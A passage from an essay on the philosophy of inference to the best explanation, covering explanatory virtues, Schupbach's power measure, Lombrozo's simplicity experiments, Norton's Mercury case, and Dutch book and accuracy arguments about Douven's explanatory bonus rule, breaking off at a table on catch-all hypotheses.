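Scope is how much of the evidence a hypothesis explains. The mouse hypothesis explains the scratching, the footsteps and the cheese, while the flatmate hypothesis doesn't explain the scratching. Thagard's consilience is similar, since one theory is more consilient than another if it explains more classes of facts. It is unclear whether scratching and footsteps are one class or two. Thagard concluded that variety matters more than number, and that we should not expect a neat definition of variety.

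His own example of oxygen shows how hard it can be to compare scope. Chemists before Lavoisier thought that a burning metal gives off a substance called phlogiston and leaves a powder behind. Lavoisier thought that the metal combines with oxygen from the air. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, points out that one theory had phlogiston leaving wherever the other had oxygen entering, so most reactions that fitted one also fitted the other. The phlogiston theory even explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do, which the oxygen theory could not. In Norton's view, weight decided the matter, because the powder is heavier than the metal and phlogiston would therefore need to have negative weight.

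Precision is how exactly a hypothesis explains the evidence, and we can judge it by what the hypothesis excludes. The hypothesis that a ghost is responsible excludes nothing. In 1965 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint radiation from all over the sky. Almost any theory of the universe allows for some such radiation, because electrically charged matter gives it off. The Big Bang theory was more precise, because it implied that the radiation's energy would be spread across wavelengths as it is for a body at a uniform temperature. Penzias and Wilson had measured only one wavelength, so their result could not show whether the radiation had this spread. Measurements from a satellite launched in 1989 showed that it did.

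An explanation has a mechanism if it describes the steps by which the effect came about. Darwin complained that people who cited a "plan of creation" were only restating the facts. His own theory had a mechanism, but it was incomplete, because he couldn't trace the stages by which a light-sensitive nerve became an eagle's eye. So a mechanism can be more or less complete, and one way to judge it is to ask how many of its steps have evidence of their own.

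Unity is easy to confuse with scope. The story about the pipes and the flatmate covers as much as the mouse hypothesis, but only by joining two unrelated explanations. A rough test of unity is whether the same part of a hypothesis explains several of the facts. Physicists gained unity in the 1860s when they identified light as an electromagnetic wave, so that one theory covered optics, electricity and magnetism. Norton doubts that anyone has a general way to tell unification from mere conjunction, and the rough test doesn't provide one, since people can disagree about what counts as one part.

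Simplicity has several measures. Thagard's depends on the extra assumptions a theory needs to explain the facts. Newton's theory that light consists of particles, for example, needed a new assumption for each new fact. To explain the coloured rings that appear when a lens rests on flat glass, he supposed that the particles have alternating "fits" of passing through and bouncing back. To explain what certain crystals do to light, he supposed that rays have sides.

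Psychologists usually measure an explanation's simplicity by counting its causes. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, consider counting only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained. If builders left a hole and a mouse came in through it, there are two causes, but only the builders' mistake is unexplained. *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) treats the ordinary notion of simplicity as a mixture of such considerations. One reason it gives for wanting simplicity is that people can otherwise "improve" any explanation by adding exceptions and mechanisms.

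A hypothesis fits background beliefs better the less a person would have to give up to accept it. Thagard's third criterion, analogy, belongs here, since it favours explanations that resemble ones we already accept. Darwin, for example, described at length how breeders change pigeons and cattle by choosing which ones reproduce, then argued that nature selects in a similar way. Analogy can also mislead. Early wave theorists modelled light on sound, but sound vibrates along its direction of travel, while light vibrates across it. Newton had used the same comparison against the wave theory, because sound bends around obstacles and light seemed to travel in straight lines.

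This last virtue, plausibility, differs from the others. It is a good reason to believe an explanation, but it doesn't measure how much understanding the explanation would give. Elliott's *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism* compares two explanations of why we can see stars that are millions of light years away. On one, the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and light has had time to arrive. On the other, which some creationists hold, the universe is less than 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. Elliott argues that the second explanation, though wildly implausible, would explain the starlight just as well if it were true.

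Elliott makes the same claim about simplicity, scope and the avoidance of ad hoc assumptions. The claim is harder to accept for scope, at least when scope concerns the evidence itself. If the flatmate took the cheese, the residents would still not understand the scratching.

### When the virtues conflict

Thagard saw that his criteria could conflict. A theory that explains more kinds of fact may need more assumptions, and a radically new theory may be simple and wide in scope but unlike anything already accepted. Precision and mechanism can also conflict with unity, because a more exact description of how one device works fits fewer other devices.

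Thagard gave no rule for settling these conflicts and concluded that applying his criteria is "a very complicated matter". Norton thinks this was inevitable, because Thagard tried to clarify one vague notion, "better explanation", by using three other vague notions.

We can often rank explanations without a rule for weighting their virtues. The mouse explanation has greater scope than the flatmate explanation and is simpler and more unified than the combined one. Neither rival is clearly better on any other virtue, so the mouse explanation ranks first however people weight the virtues. The weights matter when each candidate is better in some respect, as oxygen and phlogiston each were for a while, and people most want a method in these cases.

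### A measure of explanatory power

Some philosophers have tried to replace the list with a single number. In 2011 Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed a measure of explanatory power, which compares how probable the hypothesis is if the evidence occurs with how probable it is if the evidence does not occur:

power = [P(h|e) − P(h|not-e)] / [P(h|e) + P(h|not-e)]

The score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means that the hypothesis makes no difference to how much we should expect the evidence.

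Suppose that there are two named candidates, A and B, and that everything else together has a probability of 0.3:

| | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Everything else | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.73 |

The evidence has a probability of 0.09 + 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.42, and dividing each product by 0.42 gives the posteriors, which are 0.214 for A and 0.714 for B. To calculate A's power, we also need the probability of A if the evidence had not occurred, which is (0.1 × 0.1)/0.58, or about 0.017. A's power is then (0.214 − 0.017)/(0.214 + 0.017), or 0.85. B's probability if the evidence had not occurred is 0.517, which gives B a power of 0.16. So A is a much more powerful explanation than B, but B is more than three times as probable.

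The reason is that the prior cancels out. Dividing P(h|e) by P(h|not-e) gives

[P(e|h) / P(not-e|h)] × [P(not-e) / P(e)]

The second factor is the same for every candidate, so the order depends only on the likelihoods. Ranking by power would put a burglary staged by the husband above a real one.

Precision and scope raise an explanation's score on this measure when they make the evidence more probable, but the score doesn't depend on whether the explanation gives a mechanism. Explaining opium's effect by its "dormitive power," for example, scores a perfect 1, because anything with that power is certain to make people sleepy.

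Schupbach, in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, now finds such measures unsuitable for choosing what to infer. Adding any detail that makes the evidence slightly more probable raises the score, however improbable the detail is. Posteriors have the opposite fault. "A mouse or a ghost" is at least as probable as "a mouse", so someone who always chose the most probable statement would never infer anything informative. He and David Glass therefore defend a compromise, which the statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1968:

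goodness = log [P(e|h) × √P(h) / P(e)]

The square root gives the prior some weight, but less than it has in the posterior. In the example, the quantity in brackets is about 0.68 for A and 0.92 for B, so B ranks first.

The compromise doesn't always rank explanations in the same order as their posteriors. If B's prior is 0.3 instead of 0.6, and everything else takes up the difference, B's posterior is 0.5 and A's is 0.3, but the figures in brackets are 0.91 for B and 0.95 for A. A now ranks first, despite being less probable, because it accounts for the evidence much better. That ranking may suit someone deciding which idea to pursue, but not someone deciding what to believe.

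### Aliens with two symptoms

Experiments on simplicity provide some of the best evidence about how people rank explanations. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to act as doctors on a planet with 750 aliens. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, a second causes only sore minttels, and a third only the spots. The students chose the explanation of Treda's symptoms that they found most satisfying.

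In the first experiment, Lombrozo gave some of the 48 students no information about how common the diseases were, and 96 per cent of these chose the single disease. That may be sensible, because having two diseases is less probable than having one if all three are equally common. So in the second experiment Lombrozo told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. The disease that causes both symptoms always affected 50 of the 750 aliens. The numbers for the other two diseases varied, and in some versions an alien was more likely to have both than to have the single disease. In the most extreme version they affected 610 and 620 aliens, which made having both ten times as probable as having the single disease.

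The third experiment used 108 other students and gave them no totals. They watched 75 aliens take a test for each disease and had to form their own impression of how common it was. These are the shares that chose the single disease in the versions common to both experiments:

| Probability of the single disease compared with the pair | Told the numbers | Saw the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
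| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

The students responded to the frequencies, but not enough. Those who were told the numbers chose as if they had started out thinking the single disease about four times as probable as the pair, and then used the numbers correctly. Ignorance of the arithmetic doesn't explain this, since 69 per cent of them could work out the probability of two things happening together when Lombrozo set it as a separate problem.

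The students were asked for the most *satisfying* explanation, and an improbable explanation can be satisfying, but other results count against defending their choices this way. In the third experiment the students also estimated how common each disease was. When the pair was twice as probable as the single disease, those who had chosen the single disease estimated that it affected 19 per cent of aliens, while the others estimated 8 per cent. The true figure was about 7 per cent. Lombrozo argues that the choice distorted the estimate, and not the reverse, because the exaggeration appeared only when the single disease was improbable.

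The last experiment, with another 48 students, used numbers that made the pair of diseases one and a half times as probable as the single disease. In the second experiment, 61 per cent had chosen the single disease on these numbers. When Lombrozo asked for the most *likely* explanation instead, 46 per cent still chose it, which was not a statistically significant drop. When she told students that 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17 per cent chose it. People seem to use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they don't know, and to stop when someone gives them the figure.

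This supports Lipton's claim that loveliness guides judgements of likeliness, at least for one virtue and for students reasoning about invented diseases. But the preference for simple explanations varies with causal structure. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found it strongest in cases like Treda's, where one cause competes with two causes of two separate effects. It was weaker when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil, in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, suggest that people take simplicity as a sign of a high prior and complexity as a sign of a good fit to the evidence, so their preference depends on which of these they are thinking about more.

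### Whose standards, and why trust them?

People disagree about which explanations are lovely. The Scottish physicist and optics pioneer David Brewster rejected the wave theory of light mainly because it required an invisible medium, the ether, to fill all of space. He could not think the Creator guilty of "so clumsy a contrivance". Others found the theory beautiful. Lipton calls the worry that loveliness varies from person to person Hungerford's objection, after the novelist who wrote that beauty is in the eye of the beholder.

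Some of the variation is harmless, because people who want to know different things can both be right, like the peasant and the official who explained the famine. Other differences come from background beliefs. Norton thinks this is why Darwin's critics and supporters could read the same book and disagree without either side making an error in logic. Any method that relies on background beliefs allows such disagreement, so it is not a special problem for IBE. The objection is more serious when people share their beliefs and the evidence but weight the virtues differently, and nothing in Thagard or Lipton shows that one side must be wrong.

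Even if everyone agreed on which explanation was loveliest, it might not be true. Besides appealing to Hume, Lipton could answer this, Voltaire's objection, by defending each virtue separately. Precision is easy to defend, since precise predictions seldom come true by luck. A simple hypothesis is less likely to fit accidents in the data, which is why, as Lombrozo notes, complicated hypotheses often match past observations closely and predict new ones badly. Newton defended simplicity more boldly, claiming that nature "is pleased with simplicity". A comparable reason for trusting mechanism or unity is harder to find.

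Lovely theories can be false. In 1918 the mathematician Hermann Weyl extended Einstein's theory of gravity to include electromagnetism. Einstein praised the result warmly but opposed it, because it implied that atoms could not emit light in the sharp, stable colours we observe. We can't judge from one case how reliable loveliness is. We would need to know how lovely theories have fared in general, and any sample would be open to the same doubts as Stanford's sample of three theories of heredity.

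### Rival models of explanation

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is, and this could affect how explanations rank. In *Does IBE Require a 'Model' of Explanation?*, Cabrera considers three accounts. On the best-known account, explaining a fact means deducing it from laws of nature. On the second, it means describing the fact's causes, and on the third, it means fitting the fact into a system that covers many others. The first account would rule out "a burglar broke in" as the conclusion of an inference to the best explanation, because that statement contains no law.

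Cabrera uses an example from quantum physics to argue against accepting all three kinds of explanation and using whichever suits the case. Two particles that once interacted can give matching results when physicists measure them far apart, and experiments have made it very hard to explain this by ordinary causes. Standard quantum theory explains the matches by a few general principles that also cover chemical bonds and much else, so it may be the best unifying explanation. The best *causal* explanation might be a theory on which measuring a particle influences its past. If standard quantum theory implies that there is no such influence, someone who accepts both kinds of inference would have to believe both that the influence exists and that it doesn't.

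Cabrera proposes dropping the accounts of explanation and keeping the virtues. On this view, a hypothesis counts as an explanation for the purposes of IBE if its overall score on the virtues is high enough, and the hypothesis with the highest score is the best explanation. People can then use IBE without first settling the old dispute over what an explanation is.

However, the same conflict arises over how to weight the virtues. Suppose, with invented scores, that the backwards-causing theory gets 0.9 for mechanism and 0.3 for unity, and the standard theory gets the reverse. With equal weights they tie, so giving either virtue more weight decides which ranks higher. Someone who thinks explanation is about causes will naturally give mechanism more weight. Cabrera acknowledges that defenders of IBE still have to say how to combine the virtues.

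### The orbit of Mercury

Norton's objection is more radical. He examined seven episodes in the history of science and concluded that explanatory virtue played almost no part in the winning theory's success. The theory only had to fit the evidence, and it won because its rivals either contradicted the facts or relied on assumptions with no evidence behind them, which he calls "evidential debt".

Mercury is a fair test, because almost everyone finds Einstein's general theory of relativity lovely. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun moves forward slightly with each orbit. Astronomers using Newton's theory could account for all but about 43 seconds of arc per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. By 1915 they had four main explanations for the remainder:

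- An unseen planet, or a ring of them, lies near the sun. Astronomers had failed to find any planet that was large enough.
- The sun is flattened. It would have to be much flatter than it looks.
- Gravity weakens with distance slightly faster than Newton thought, with an exponent of 2.0000001574 instead of 2. The moon's motion ruled this out.
- The thin cloud of dust around the sun pulls on Mercury. Other evidence indicated that the dust was far too sparse.

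In November 1915 Einstein showed that his theory gave the right figure without any special hypothesis.

Norton then imagines that astronomers had found the missing planet, which they had already named Vulcan. Newton's theory would have triumphed. Einstein's would have been just as lovely as before, but it would have been in trouble because it would still have added 43 seconds of arc per century to Mercury's motion when Vulcan's gravity already accounted for them.

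The story doesn't show as much as Norton thinks. If Vulcan had existed, Einstein's theory would not have explained Mercury's motion, so Lipton would not have ranked it first either. Evidential debt also looks a lot like one of the virtues. Physicists praised Einstein's explanation because it needed no arbitrary numbers, and Thagard counts an explanation as simple when it needs few extra assumptions. Norton can reply that finding Vulcan would have discharged the debt without making the solar system any simpler, so evidence must be what counts. This is a good reply, but it applies only once the evidence is in. Until then, scientists still have to decide whether to prefer the theory that assumes less.

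Norton's judgment of the theory is also hard to reconcile with his argument. He agrees with Weyl that observation is not the theory's chief support, and says its strongest support comes from "our aesthetic appreciation". He may mean this as a comment on how weak the other evidence is, but it gives loveliness a larger role than the Mercury case alone would suggest.

Norton is more convincing about how investigators spend their effort. Most of the work in the Mercury case was measuring the sun, the moon and the dust. The residents would likewise learn more from checking the skirting board for holes than from debating which story is more elegant.

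### Failing with the truth on the list

A good list can still produce the wrong winner in several ways:

- People may rank by fit with the evidence and neglect the prior. They then choose A over B, or the staged burglary over the real one.
- They may do the opposite and let a false background belief push the truth down, as physicists did with Einstein's light quanta. Cabrera's overview of IBE describes how most of them resisted the idea for about twenty years. In 1916 Robert Millikan, an experimental physicist, called it "bold, not to say reckless".
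- The evidence may be misleading. In 1894 the German physicist Philipp Lenard was deciding whether the rays inside an electrical vacuum tube were streams of matter or waves in the ether. Heinrich Hertz had found that the rays did not move a nearby magnet, as a stream of charged particles should. This helped to persuade Lenard to put waves first. Three years later J. J. Thomson's experiments made a powerful case for charged particles, which we now call electrons.
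- People may treat candidates as rivals when both are partly right. Thomson thought that he had refuted the wave theory, but in 1927 Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer found that electrons also behave like waves. Schupbach's example is Parkinson's disease, which usually results from several genetic and environmental factors together. A doctor who has to choose between "a gene" and "pesticides" may get the wrong answer although both are on the list.
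- A liking for one virtue may distort the evidence itself, as when Lombrozo's students overestimated how common their chosen disease was.
- Two candidates may be so close that a small error reverses them. In the second version of the example with A and B, their scores on Schupbach's compromise were 0.95 and 0.91. Raising B's prior from 0.3 to 0.33 would be enough to put B first.

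## Does ranking by explanation conflict with the rules of probability?

Ranking candidates by how well they explain the evidence can produce a different order from ranking them by posterior probability, as Schupbach's compromise did with A and B. Most philosophers who work on probability say that belief should then follow the posteriors. Van Fraassen argued in 1989 that inference to the best explanation (IBE) therefore serves no useful purpose.

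### Bayes' rule and a bonus

Bayes' rule is a rule for changing one's mind. When you learn a piece of evidence E and nothing else, your new probability for a hypothesis H should be its posterior, which you can work out from probabilities you already had:

new P(H) = [P(H) × P(E|H)] / [the same product, added up over all the rival hypotheses]

Suppose the residents with the missing cheese have ruled out everything except a mouse and the flatmate, and think these two equally probable. They listen for scratching during the night. The probability of hearing some is 0.8 if there is a mouse and 0.4 if the flatmate is to blame, because other things in the house sometimes make a similar noise. They hear scratching. Multiplying each explanation's initial probability by the probability of scratching under that explanation gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mouse and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the flatmate. These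 add up to 0.6, so the mouse's new probability is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667.

Nothing in this calculation mentions explanation. Someone might think that the mouse deserves extra credit for explaining the noise better. Van Fraassen sketched a rule of this kind in order to attack it, and Igor Douven later made it precise and defended it. On Douven's version, you add a fixed bonus to the product of the best explanation before dividing:

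new P(H) = [P(H) × P(E|H) + bonus for H] / [the same sum, added up over all the rival hypotheses]

With a bonus of 0.1, the mouse hypothesis gets a probability of (0.4 + 0.1)/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.714. If two hypotheses tie for best, they split the bonus. In Douven's simulations, the best explanation is the one that makes the evidence most probable.

Van Fraassen poses a dilemma for anyone who puts IBE in terms of probability. If their rule always agrees with Bayes' rule, it is redundant. If it sometimes disagrees, as the bonus rule does, a bookmaker can offer them a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that they will think fair but that together guarantee a loss.

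### A certain loss

The argument, which van Fraassen took from David Lewis, assumes that people's probabilities determine the prices they think fair for bets. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.6 will buy or sell for £6 a bet that pays £10 if the claim is true.

Suppose the residents plan to use the bonus rule, and the bookmaker knows this. The bookmaker proposes three bets:

1. Before the night, the residents sell a bet that pays the bookmaker £210 if there is a mouse. If they hear no scratching, the bet is off and they return the money. Given scratching, their present probability for a mouse is 0.667, so their price is £140.
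2. Also before the night, they buy a bet that pays £10 if they hear scratching. Its probability is 0.6, so they pay £6.
3. If they do hear scratching, they buy back a bet that pays £210 if there is a mouse. The bonus has raised their probability to 0.714, so they now think £150 a fair price.

| | Scratching | No scratching |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the mouse bet | +£140 | £0 |
| Bet on scratching | +£4 | −£6 |
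| Buy a mouse bet | −£150 | £0 |
| Total | −£6 | −£6 |

The residents lose £6 whether or not there is a mouse. If there is one, they owe £210 on the bet they sold and collect £210 on the one they bought. The bookmaker doesn't need to know whether there is a mouse to make this profit. Residents who used Bayes' rule would have sold and bought at the same price.

Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a loss in one respect may be worth accepting for a gain in another. Few people meet this bookmaker, so a rule that does better in ordinary life might still be the one to use. Douven added that the residents could see the loss coming and refuse the last bet. He also pointed out that they could choose different starting probabilities, from which Bayes' rule would lead them to the same 0.714 without exposing them to a Dutch book.

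Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who defends Bayes' rule, finds neither escape convincing. When the last bet comes, the residents' own probabilities favour taking it at any price below £150, whatever bets they already hold, so refusing means acting against those probabilities. Nor can they change the starting point if they have good records of how often the noise occurs. To reach the bonus rule's results by Bayes' rule while keeping the probability of scratching at 0.6, they would have to say that a mouse scratches on 84 per cent of nights rather than 80, and that the noise occurs on 35 per cent of nights without a mouse rather than 40.

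Pettigrew also has an argument that does not rely on a crafty bookmaker. A theorem from 1976 implies that, judged by your starting probabilities, no other rule leads to better decisions on average than Bayes' rule. Suppose that 60 of 100 homes like the residents' have scratching, and 40 of those 60 have a mouse. Someone offers each of the 60 households a single bet that costs £70 and pays £100 if there is a mouse. Households that use the bonus rule accept, because they put the probability of a mouse at 0.714, which is more than 0.7. Households that use Bayes' rule decline. If all 60 accept, 40 gain £30 and 20 lose £70, a combined loss of £200.

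This count assumes that the starting probabilities are correct. If mice were more common than the residents supposed, the bonus could help. But anyone with reason to think so can raise the mouse's prior and then use Bayes' rule. The bonus goes to the best explanation whether or not its prior was too low.

The bonus also makes probabilities depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Suppose the residents split the flatmate hypothesis in two. A clumsy flatmate, who always scrapes the wall on the way to the fridge, has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 1. A quiet flatmate has a prior of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.25. Together they have the same prior and likelihood as the original hypothesis, so Bayes' rule still gives the mouse a probability of 0.667. But the clumsy flatmate now makes the noise most probable and gets the bonus, so the mouse's probability with the bonus rule falls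 from 0.714 to 0.571. Climenhaga (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent*, raises a related objection using cases with more than one level of explanation. A defender could avoid this result by using a different measure of explanatory quality, on which the clumsy flatmate didn't win, but would have to specify that measure.

### Does the bonus reach the truth faster?

Douven's case for the bonus rests mainly on computer simulations. An urn holds ten balls, each violet or green, so there are eleven hypotheses about how many are violet. Two simulated reasoners start by giving all eleven equal probability. The computer draws a ball and puts it back 500 times, and after each draw one reasoner updates by Bayes' rule and the other by the bonus rule. Douven ran this 1,000 times for each possible urn and recorded when each reasoner's probability for the true hypothesis first passed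 0.9. The reasoner with the bonus tended to pass 0.9 sooner. Douven suggests that a researcher testing a medical treatment would want such a rule in order to announce a result before the competition.

Pettigrew answers that a terrible rule can easily be fast in this sense. Someone could ignore the first nine draws, count the violet balls after the tenth, and become permanently certain that the urn contains exactly that number. If this rule ever reaches the truth, it does so on the tenth draw, which is very fast. But if half the balls are violet, ten draws contain exactly five violet ones only about a quarter of the time, so the rule leaves the person permanently wrong the other three quarters of the time.

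Douven also compared the two reasoners' accuracy, using a standard measure that penalises the square of the distance from the truth. At each of five checkpoints, the reasoner with the bonus was more likely to be the more accurate one. However, it was only slightly more accurate in those cases, and much less accurate in the cases where the reasoner using Bayes' rule did better.

The 60 homes with scratching follow the same pattern. In the 40 with a mouse, the bonus raises the probability of a mouse from 0.667 to 0.714, which lowers the penalty from 0.11 to 0.08. In the other 20, it raises the penalty from 0.44 to 0.51. So the bonus rule is more accurate in two homes out of three, but its average penalty is slightly higher (0.224 compared with 0.222). Douven thinks it reasonable to prefer being more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew compares this to a drug that has an equal chance of helping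 slightly, helping a little more, or making the patient far worse. Few people would take the drug, even though it does better than no treatment in two cases out of three.

Other simulations have extended Douven's results. Trpin and Pellert (2019), in *Inference to the best explanation in uncertain evidential situations*, had two simulated reasoners estimate the bias of a coin when they were only partly sure which way it had landed. A version of the bonus rule gave the true bias a high probability more often than its Bayesian counterpart did. Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated groups whose members averaged their probabilities with those of like-minded neighbours. Some bonus rules were also more accurate on average than Bayes' rule in these groups. Pettigrew objects that the supposed Bayesians were not using Bayes' rule throughout, because averaging is a different way of responding to other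 people's opinions. That seems right, although averaging may be closer to what real people can do.

The most realistic test so far comes from finance. De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, used a well-known computer model of a stock market in which traders switch between four strategies. Each of their 289 hypotheses gave a different pair of values for two unknown numbers describing one of the strategies. They simulated each hypothesis 10,000 times to find how probable it made different patterns of prices. They then compared Bayes' rule with several rules that reward every hypothesis, not just the best one, in proportion to how well it explains the data. They made this comparison in 20 scenarios, which combined two market settings, five choices of the true hypothesis and two measures of performance.

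One explanatory rule did best in 15 cases, though it came last in some others, and Bayes' rule did best in 3. De Pretis and colleagues conclude that neither explanatory rules nor Bayes' rule is better in general, though they think combining explanation with probability is promising.

The design favoured rules that respond strongly to evidence. The winning rule scores a hypothesis by multiplying its likelihood by its posterior. Because all 289 hypotheses had the same prior, this gives exactly the probabilities Bayes' rule would give if the same evidence had arrived twice. In the residents example, it would give the mouse a probability of 0.8. Counting evidence twice does little harm when the evidence is typical of what the true hypothesis predicts, and De Pretis and colleagues always used the outcome that the true hypothesis made most probable. A run of untypical prices would have been a harder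 test. In each of the 10 cases, the rules all ranked the same hypothesis first, though it was the true one in only 2, and they differed only in the probability they gave it.

### Using explanation to estimate the probabilities

Many philosophers reply to van Fraassen that belief should follow Bayes' rule, but that this doesn't make IBE redundant. Bayes' rule uses priors and likelihoods but doesn't supply them. The woman with the broken lock needed to know how often burglars leave a scene like hers, a figure she wouldn't have in real life. Samir Okasha, Lipton and others suggest that she can use her judgment of how good an explanation is as a rough guide to these probabilities.

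Dellsén shows how this could work with a detective who finds a woman dead from a gunshot. Her brother reported the death, and there is no suicide note. The detective thinks of three explanations: the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired an assassin. The brother's guilt explains the missing note better than suicide does, which corresponds to a higher likelihood. Hired killers are very rare, so the brother is a more plausible culprit than an assassin, which corresponds to a higher prior. The detective therefore ranks the brother first without calculating anything, and this matches the ranking from Bayes' rule. Dellsén compares this to finding the tallest person in a room by lining everyone up in order of height, without measuring anyone.

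Two explanations can be nearly equal, or each can be better in a different respect. Suicide is more plausible beforehand than an assassin but explains the missing note less well, so the detective has to judge which difference matters more. Ranking by explanation may also be biased, as when Lombrozo's students favoured a single disease too strongly.

A deeper difficulty is that it is unclear what this guide is supposed to lead people to. On the most permissive version of Bayesianism, any starting probabilities (priors) are acceptable as long as they are consistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical neighbour who gives good explanations even higher priors than you do, but for no reason connected with explanation. Lipton couldn't advise this neighbour to raise those priors, since they are already higher than yours, and if all consistent priors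 are equally acceptable, it is unclear what else he could advise.

Jonathan Weisberg prefers a stricter view, on which some priors are better than others and explanation helps to say which. An old principle recommends giving possibilities equal priors when there is no reason to favour any of them, but the resulting priors depend on how one divides the possibilities. If the residents consider "the flatmate" and "not the flatmate", the flatmate gets a prior of one half. If they consider the flatmate, a mouse and a neighbour, the flatmate gets one third. Weisberg suggests that explanatory considerations can favour some divisions over others, and that people could average the results if several remain. He admits he can't yet say how to weight them. Dellsén agrees that IBE fits a stricter Bayesianism better, since otherwise a preference for good explanations could be neither right nor wrong.

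This answer removes van Fraassen's dilemma, because a method can be useful by leading people who can't calculate the probabilities to roughly the results they would get by calculating. But it makes IBE less ambitious than Harman wanted. He thought judgements about explanation came first and probabilities rested on them, whereas this answer makes probability the standard.

### Does explaining add any evidence?

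In 2013 William Roche and Elliott Sober argued that explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant. They hold that once you know the evidence, learning that a hypothesis would explain it, if true, makes no difference to the hypothesis's probability. In symbols, with X for the claim that H would explain E if H were true:

P(H | E and X) = P(H | E)

In one of their examples, hospital records show that 800 of every 1,000 patients with lung cancer were smokers. A new patient has lung cancer, so the probability that this patient smoked is 0.8. The doctor then learns that smoking causes lung cancer, and so would explain the patient's illness. The probability is still 0.8, because the records already reflect smoking's effect on lung cancer.

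Kevin McCain and Ted Poston reply that evidence can get stronger without changing the probability. In McCain and Poston (2024), *Explanatory Reasoning & Informativeness*, they give the example of an ordinary-looking die. You think the probability that it won't land on 1 is 5/6. Someone then rolls it a million times, and it lands on 1 about a sixth of the time. Your probability is still 5/6, but you have far more evidence for it. A causal explanation of how smoking leads to cancer similarly strengthens the evidence for the connection. If part of the records turned out to be fabricated, a doctor who knew the mechanism would still have reason to connect smoking with the disease.

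Critics say that ordinary probability already accounts for the die example, because the million rolls raise the probability that the die is fair. McCain and Poston accept that this may be right about the die but deny that it is right about every case. If enough reliable witnesses have settled a question, further independent witnesses may add support without changing your probability.

Their reply shows why a doctor should want the mechanism as well as the records, but it doesn't refute the equation for a doctor whose records are sound. The case is also unlike most inferences to the best explanation, which people seldom make with good records of the frequencies. When the woman sees that a burglar would account for both the broken lock and the missing valuables, she is working out roughly what the likelihood is, not adding evidence to a likelihood she already knows.

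### Do better explanations say too much?

Before his objection about bad lots, van Fraassen argued that the features that make a theory explanatory can't be reasons to believe it. His reason was that a better explanation gives more information, and a claim that gives more information is less likely to be true because it can be false in more ways. For example, "a mouse came in through a hole that the builders left" explains more than "there is a mouse", but it can't be more probable.

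According to the encyclopedia, the better explanation obviously has more ways of being false only when it is the other theory with something added. Most people think that special relativity explains better than Lorentz's equivalent theory, but it's unclear in what sense relativity has more ways of being false. McCain and Poston make the same point about Newton's laws, which replaced Kepler's account of planetary motion rather than simply adding to it.

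They also argue that the objection would rule out nearly all new beliefs, because adding any uncertain belief lowers the probability that all your beliefs are true. If you draw a card from a full pack, the probability that it isn't the king of hearts is about 0.98, but someone who refused to lower the probability of their whole set of beliefs could not believe that it isn't.

McCain and Poston then show what happens to the explanation itself. There are two established facts and exactly two possible explanations of them. The first explanation has a prior of 0.3 and gives each fact a probability of 0.9. The second has a prior of 0.7 and gives each fact a probability of only 0.3. If each explanation makes the two facts independent of each other, the first explanation's posterior is:

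(0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.79

The explanation's probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.79 because it accounts for the two facts so well. This is the change that matters to someone deciding whether to believe it, even though adding the explanation to the facts lowers the probability of the whole set of beliefs from 1 to 0.79.

This seems a good answer to the general objection. Van Fraassen's logical point still holds for details that don't help explain the evidence. Residents who believe in the builders' hole as well as the mouse need separate evidence for the hole, even if it makes the story sound better.

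### How people change their probabilities

Douven and Schupbach reported in 2015 that judgements about explanation led people to revise their probabilities differently from how Bayes' rule requires. According to a 1991 survey, people who can think of an explanation for a possible event tend to overestimate how likely it is.

Departing from Bayes' rule need not make people less accurate. Douven found in 2016 that participants who gave explanation more weight in these experiments tended to be more accurate. This doesn't contradict Pettigrew's argument, which concerns people who start with the right numbers and calculate perfectly. Participants who responded too weakly to evidence would benefit from anything that pushed them further in the right direction. Lombrozo's students needed the opposite correction, because they already favored a single cause too strongly. So the experiments don't support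 the same explanatory bonus for everyone, and they leave open whether people would do even better if they could see the frequencies.

### The hypothesis that stands for everything else

McCain and Poston's calculation assumes exactly two possible explanations, and Douven's urn has exactly eleven possible contents. De Pretis and colleagues note that they ruled out from the start the possibility that the truth lies outside their family of models. In all three cases the list is certain to include the true hypothesis, so g is 1, and the results can't show how either rule performs when the true hypothesis is missing.

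Bayes' rule does leave room for missing hypotheses. The probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 1, so a careful reasoner includes a catch-all hypothesis. Suppose the residents haven't yet thought of a mouse. They give the flatmate a prior of 0.3, a neighbour with a key 0.2, and "something else" 0.5. More cheese disappears the next night, which has a probability of 0.8 if the flatmate is responsible and 0.2 if the neighbour is. To find the flatmate's posterior, they also need the probability of a second theft under "something else".

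| Likelihood of the catch-all | Calculation | Posterior of the flatmate |
|---|---|---|
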